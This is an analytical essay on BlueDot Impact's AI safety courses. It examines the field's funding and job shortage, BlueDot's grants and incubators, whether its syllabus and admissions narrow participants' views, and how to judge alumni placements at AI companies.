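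### The case for 100,000 people

In late 2025 BlueDot wrote that the AI safety field needed to grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent worst-case scenarios. It did not explain how it arrived at the target.

To grow fifty-fold in five years, the field would have to multiply its workforce by about 2.2 every year. More than half of its workers would always be in their first year, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of supervisors. Paying 100,000 people $100,000 each, slightly less than Kairos offers its most junior generalists, would cost $10 billion a year. Coefficient Giving was expected to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, according to a mid-2026 digest of funders based partly on guesswork. Governments and companies would have to pay for most of the growth.

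BlueDot may be right that there is enough important work for 100,000 people, but that doesn't mean there are funded jobs doing it. BlueDot's own example is protective equipment for a pandemic, which it knew of fewer than ten people working on full time. It estimated that adequate stockpiles for North America could cost $1 billion to $20 billion, and graduates can't be hired to build them until someone funds the work.

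*Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) similarly concluded that the field as a whole was held back more by a shortage of money and jobs than by a lack of interest. In May 2023 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 110 roles in AI safety and policy, of which only 28 were entry-level research or software jobs in the United States. Of the 40 operations listings, nine were general applications that weren't for a specific job.

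The number of jobs has grown since then. Barnes counted more than 300 listings in September 2025. But the number of applicants has grown too, and a count of listings on one day is not comparable with the number of fellows who finish in a year. If each listing stayed up for three months, 300 at any time would mean about 1,200 jobs a year. Many of those would be too senior for someone who had just finished a fellowship.

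Philanthropic money is creating some jobs. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million over two years, and Kairos grew from three people in January 2026 to 12, with ten posts open. BlueDot is hiring too. But both organisations mostly find and train other people, who will also need jobs. Funding can rise much faster than the number of jobs because distributing it takes staff. The reviewer cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and grantmakers complain that they lack time to assess promising projects.

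### BlueDot's grants and founder programmes

BlueDot now tries to create positions as well as fill them. When it announced its second incubator week for founders, it argued that the field needed new organisations, "not just more people flowing into existing ones". In September 2026 it published *What we're building at BlueDot*, about its strategy of finding what its *About this blog* calls "capable owners" for the most important problems. *Don't just get a job, solve the problem* followed in November, and BlueDot now advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs.

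The advice makes sense for someone who can raise money or has savings. Without an income, though, a person can't work on a problem for long, and BlueDot's grants are meant to help with that. BlueDot's *Grants* gives these totals:

| Grant | Number | Total awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Seed, for new projects | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |
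| Media | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |

Most of the 1,359 rapid grants are too small to pay anyone for long. BlueDot reported that most of the first 77 paid for computing and access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars at a time. One of the larger grants, for $4,800, went to a group in Poland whose meetups drew hundreds of people, dozens of whom went on to BlueDot courses.

Career transition grants are big enough to replace a salary for a while. BlueDot has published no outcomes for them, although it should have good data. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* asks grantees for weekly updates and a final report, and requires them to return unspent money if they get a full-time job. BlueDot could therefore report how many of the 84 grantees found work, and how quickly. It should report these results separately from course outcomes, because applicants don't need to have taken a course,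 and it should not count the grant itself as a job.

The founder programmes have slightly more results to report. Seven people attended the first incubator week, which aimed to produce at least one pair of co-founders. Just afterwards, BlueDot was unsure whether it had succeeded. It then gave £50,000 to Exona, a start-up that prices the risks of AI models. A month after the event, Exona had raised more money and was hiring. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* now reports that past cohorts had 50 participants and have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. It doesn't say how many organisations share the money, so one company could account for most of it. It also doesn't say how many people the organisations employ or whether any had raised funds before taking part.

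BlueDot also tried what it called a startup studio, in which its staff study a problem in depth and then recruit an experienced entrepreneur to tackle it. They began with pandemic equipment and spoke to more than 50 experts in the first three weeks, but BlueDot doesn't appear to have announced a resulting company. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes a four-day residential event for 24 people in 2026 and gives no career outcomes. The eight-week fellowship in San Francisco doesn't begin until February 2027.

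Founders create new posts instead of filling existing ones, so they avoid the usual kind of displacement, but they can still displace other projects if they compete for the same grants. One of the experienced professionals worried that encouraging everyone to found something would produce many disconnected projects when promising organisations needed help to grow. Five of the 18 had already started building something of their own, most after months of unsuccessful applications.

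### What hiring records could show

Employers already have the data to show whether suitable people or jobs are scarcer. For each type of role, they could publish how long vacancies stayed open, how many applicants they would have been willing to hire and why any search failed. Vacancies should stay open for lack of suitable applicants if people are scarcer, whereas employers should fill them quickly and turn away several people they would have been happy to hire if jobs are.

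The time taken to fill a post would not, on its own, be a reliable sign of a shortage of good applicants, because an eight-month recruitment process keeps a post open however good the applicants are. The number of applicants is also unreliable, since an employer can receive hundreds of weak applications and still be short of good ones. It would be most useful to ask employers how much worse the runner-up would have been, and then what that person did next. Their answers would give a direct estimate of the last term in the displacement formula.

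Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, and hopes it could also track the results of training programmes. If employers also used it to record failed searches and acceptable runners-up, the field would have its first systematic evidence on which jobs need more candidates.

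## Whether the course narrows the field's views and where its alumni go

Many applicants for AI safety jobs have read the same introductory material. An omission or error in that material can spread through the field, and people who learned from the same source may be slow to notice it. The danger is greater than in an established science because AI safety researchers still disagree about what the main risks are and how to reduce them.

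No published study appears to have measured what participants believed before and after this course. The evidence consists of BlueDot's syllabuses and admission rules, a few participants' recollections, and criticism of the field as a whole.

### A shared reading list

BlueDot Impact's readings reach many people who never take its courses. In its review of 2023, BlueDot estimated, without explaining how, that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses, although it had not actively encouraged them to. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed both the alignment and governance curricula on a resource page, with a version for groups that prefer to read during the session. A researcher wrote in a later forum discussion that the curriculum had become the default first reading for newcomers.

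For years, the alignment half of this material largely reflected the views of one person, Ngo. He compiled it with feedback from other experts and, according to *You can now listen to the “AI Safety Fundamentals” courses*, maintained it while working at OpenAI.

BlueDot's success may also have discouraged alternatives. In 2025 a local organiser complained that grantmakers and experienced colleagues kept asking why new groups didn't just send people to BlueDot. Erwan agreed with much of this, and said BlueDot had no real rival and would improve if it had one.

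Local groups change the syllabus. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps the course's old name but has its own eight-week programme, with no work between meetings. It still teaches beginners some of the same topics in the same order as the early 2023 course, which Reynolds lists week by week in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Both start with how AI is developing, then cover the difficulty of specifying what a system should do, and then systems that learn the wrong goal anyway.

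### What participants and critics found missing

The most specific complaint about the syllabus concerns agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. In early 2023 participants could choose it instead of governance for their last week of reading, but BlueDot later dropped it. One critic argued that the course now steers people towards the kind of experimental work that AI companies' alignment teams do, and pointed out that three of the five items in a short track on why alignment is hard were about training models with human or AI feedback.

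A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* who was thinking of starting a theory course nevertheless called the removal "quite a reasonable decision", because slow theoretical work is less useful if AGI is close and many beginners would wonder why they had to study it. That is a fair defence of a syllabus that lasts only a few weeks, but someone with a talent for theory may finish the course without knowing that such work exists.

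Participants have also asked for more disagreement. Clifford's (2023) *Thread* invited reflections on the alignment course. Michel wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some. Sarah Cheng thought the course worth the time but had hoped for more on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The course included little on either side of the question, so it did not change Cheng's mind much.

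Adding counter-arguments as optional reading would not help much. Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it was rare for more than 20 participants to open any given optional item.

A more recent complaint is that discussions of AGI strategy overlook parts of the world. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by someone working on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course but calls the Global South a "structural blind spot" because many of these discussions assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which much of the world doesn't have. The course did let the participant work on this gap, through a project to design a disease-monitoring system for places without wastewater networks.

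These are individual comments, mostly from people who liked the course, and they concern different versions of it. They identify real omissions but can't show how many participants noticed them.

### Who gets in

BlueDot also narrows the range of views through admissions. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, Ang (2026) asks applicants whether they are focused on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, or on AI in general. The course does not cover biased hiring software, measures of fairness or the full range of AI's present social effects. Ang refers people with those interests to courses on AI ethics, and those who need help with corporate compliance to professional certificates. BlueDot applies the same test to its governance course, which it describes as "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI".

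The focus on catastrophe dates back at least to the course's earlier website. Its page *What is AI Safety?* included ethics among the challenges of AI safety but said that the AI Safety Fundamentals courses mainly concerned catastrophic risks.

Telling people plainly what a course covers saves them time, but it also means that few discussion groups will include someone who thinks present harms deserve more attention than future catastrophes. Such a person would be well placed to question the readings. Work on present harms also overlaps with work on future catastrophes. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, has argued that preventing a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of alignment methods, and that both camps want independent audits.

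BlueDot Impact says recent AGI Strategy cohorts have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. These participants bring different experience, but BlueDot screened them all for interest in frontier AI.

Selection continues after the course. Fellowships often recruit from people who have taken it, and BlueDot gave most of its first 77 rapid grants to its own participants and facilitators. Some of these grants paid for more reading groups. Someone who finishes the course unconvinced has less reason to apply for these fellowships and grants, so those who stay in the field will probably agree with one another more than those who started the course did.

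### Whether the teaching changes minds

Participants' accounts differ. z0u (2024), who had left a job in the hope of finding AI safety work, raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 50% after three sessions. Clifford became much more motivated to work on the problem but could not separate the course's effect from that of events in the news. *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024) reports that discussions several times led its writer to rethink a position completely.

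The course would narrow opinion only if participants' answers moved closer together. If everyone's estimate of AI risk rose by ten percentage points, the group would be more worried, but its members would disagree as much as before.

The best evidence that discussion groups lack disagreement comes from BlueDot itself. In one exercise, participants vote on statements about AI and then discuss their differences. Jones found that the first groups "agreed probably too much", and rewrote the statements during the week to provoke more argument. The agreement could have come from the readings, admissions or bland statements. Jones also found that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking what was wrong with it. Asking for improvements may be good teaching, but it encourages people to repair the field's existing ideas more than to reject them.

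### Criticism of the wider field

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which FAR.AI published in 2024, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members did too little thinking for themselves. Some complained of deference to a few well-known thinkers. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, worried that people looked for the officially approved way to get involved.

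The interviewees included two people who built the course, Bernardi and Ngo. Bernardi was worried that a movement with so much influence on policy rested on the judgement of so few people. Ngo thought the AI safety community put too much effort into acquiring money and influence, including by favouring people who shared its concerns when awarding jobs and grants.

The interviewer also found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven interviewees broadly accepted that an AI system with the wrong goals might take over, and two explicitly rejected the idea. But the interviewees were mostly senior people, chosen partly for their diversity of opinion, so their disagreements are weak evidence of what recent alumni think. The sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose pessimistic and theoretical approach several interviewees criticised.

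In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, academics outside the AI safety community, argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. An introductory course would fit their account, but they do not analyse one.

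Funding could produce the same uniformity even without the course. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a few donors pay for much of the field's training, and describes a rush into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the rush on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Transformer is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which makes its criticism of these donors more credible.

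### Replies to the criticism

Bernardi wrote in 2024 that a field forms when people think about a problem within roughly the same framework, and that a course is an excellent way to bring this about. On this view, the course is meant to produce some convergence, and a published curriculum gives critics something specific to challenge. This argument defends shared vocabulary well but shared conclusions less well, because a framework also determines which questions people think to ask.

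BlueDot revises its syllabus often, so an omission need not last. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes a session added only a few months after the previous round. The current AGI Strategy syllabus also covers dangers besides misaligned AI. Participants choose among concentration of power, gradual loss of human influence, engineered pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. But frequent revision by one organisation does not provide the variety that several independent courses would.

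Lens Academy, a small nonprofit, now offers one such alternative, which accepts everyone without an application. *We started Lens Academy* argues that most introductions to AI safety touch on many topics without explaining why alignment is hard. *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* describes the academy's new six-week course, which is built around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and aims to win support for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

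Lens Academy therefore has wider admissions than BlueDot but a narrower reading list. Its exercises do include questions about which claims readers doubt. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant praised the course's single book for giving the discussions a common basis. That participant already believed AI safety was important before joining, and open enrolment does not prevent this kind of self-selection. A second course with a different emphasis can make the field more varied even if each course is narrow.

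### A survey that could separate admissions from teaching

BlueDot could find out how much narrowing comes from admissions and how much from teaching by giving all applicants a short questionnaire before announcing its decisions and again a few months later. The questions should cover topics on which informed people disagree, such as which risk is most serious, which research is most promising and whether safety researchers should work for AI companies.

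A simple measure of uniformity is the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares choosing each answer, this is approximately

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

With four answers chosen equally often, A is 0.25. If 70% choose one answer and 10% choose each of the others, A is 0.52. Suppose a survey produced these invented results:

| Group | A before the course | A afterwards |
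|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | Not needed |
| Everyone admitted | 0.40 | Not needed |
| Admitted just above the cutoff | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Rejected just below the cutoff | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Admissions would have raised A from 0.30 to 0.40. Among people near the cutoff, A rose by 0.15 for those who got in and by 0.05 for those who didn't. A may have risen in both groups because they followed the same news. The difference of 0.10 would be the effect of a place on the course, beyond whatever rejected applicants learned from the free readings.

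BlueDot would need to follow up with people who dropped out, because those who disagreed most may have been the first to leave. In the March 2024 alignment course, 74% of participants attended the last session before the project phase. An outside researcher should collect participants' answers and keep them from BlueDot's staff, because participants who hope for a grant or an introduction to an employer have a reason to give the answers they think BlueDot wants.

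More agreement would not always be a bad result, because people might converge after correcting a factual mistake or hearing a good argument. The questionnaire could therefore ask people to give the best case against their own view, and assessors who didn't know who had taken the course could mark the answers. If participants agreed more but also understood the opposing case better, the criticism that the course narrows views would be much weaker.

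### Jobs at AI companies

BlueDot advertises alumni at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in the field disagree about whether such jobs should count as successes.

The argument for taking safety jobs at AI companies is that they give researchers access to the models and some influence over how colleagues develop them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, told FAR.AI that the best safety research was now all empirical, which makes access more valuable.

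Transformer reports that access varies within AI companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. Useful work is also possible outside these companies. In a 2026 BlueDot project, a participant used two models with downloadable weights to test whether a method for detecting high-stakes conversations still worked in Indonesian.

Critics think that hiring safety researchers can help a company race ahead or make it look more responsible than it is. Transformer calls the latter "safety-washing", in which companies warn of catastrophe and then present their own safety research as the reason to let them continue. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, which put researchers off some projects before they began. If so, a company's safety researchers may reassure the public without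 giving it their honest findings.

Five of FAR.AI's 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three thought the safety community was too close to them. Gleave wanted more researchers independent of corporate interests. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected to trying to make AI safe by getting the right people into powerful positions at the companies. Filan thought both insiders and outside pressure were needed, and found it hard to tell which worked better. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers take notice.

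BlueDot's founders faced a related objection from the start, that a course about AGI might inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. Bernardi replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety and that, after ChatGPT, the course could add little to the attention AGI was already getting. Both points are reasonable, but applicants' intentions don't show what jobs they eventually took.

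Readers could apply either view only if BlueDot separated its placement figures by employer, team and type of work. The employer's name is not enough, because an Anthropic employee might study alignment, protect models from theft, lobby legislators or train a more capable model. The team's name can also be misleading, since training models with human feedback, for example, is an alignment technique that also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

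Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 alumni have found jobs: 60 at nonprofits, universities and public bodies, 25 in safety work at AI companies and 15 in other work at those companies. Someone who wants safety researchers inside the companies would count 85 successes. Someone who gives no credit for company jobs would count 60, and someone who thinks a company job does as much harm as a job elsewhere does good would count a net 20. BlueDot could publish the totals for the three job groups without identifying anyone, and it should leave out people who already had the same job when they applied to the course.
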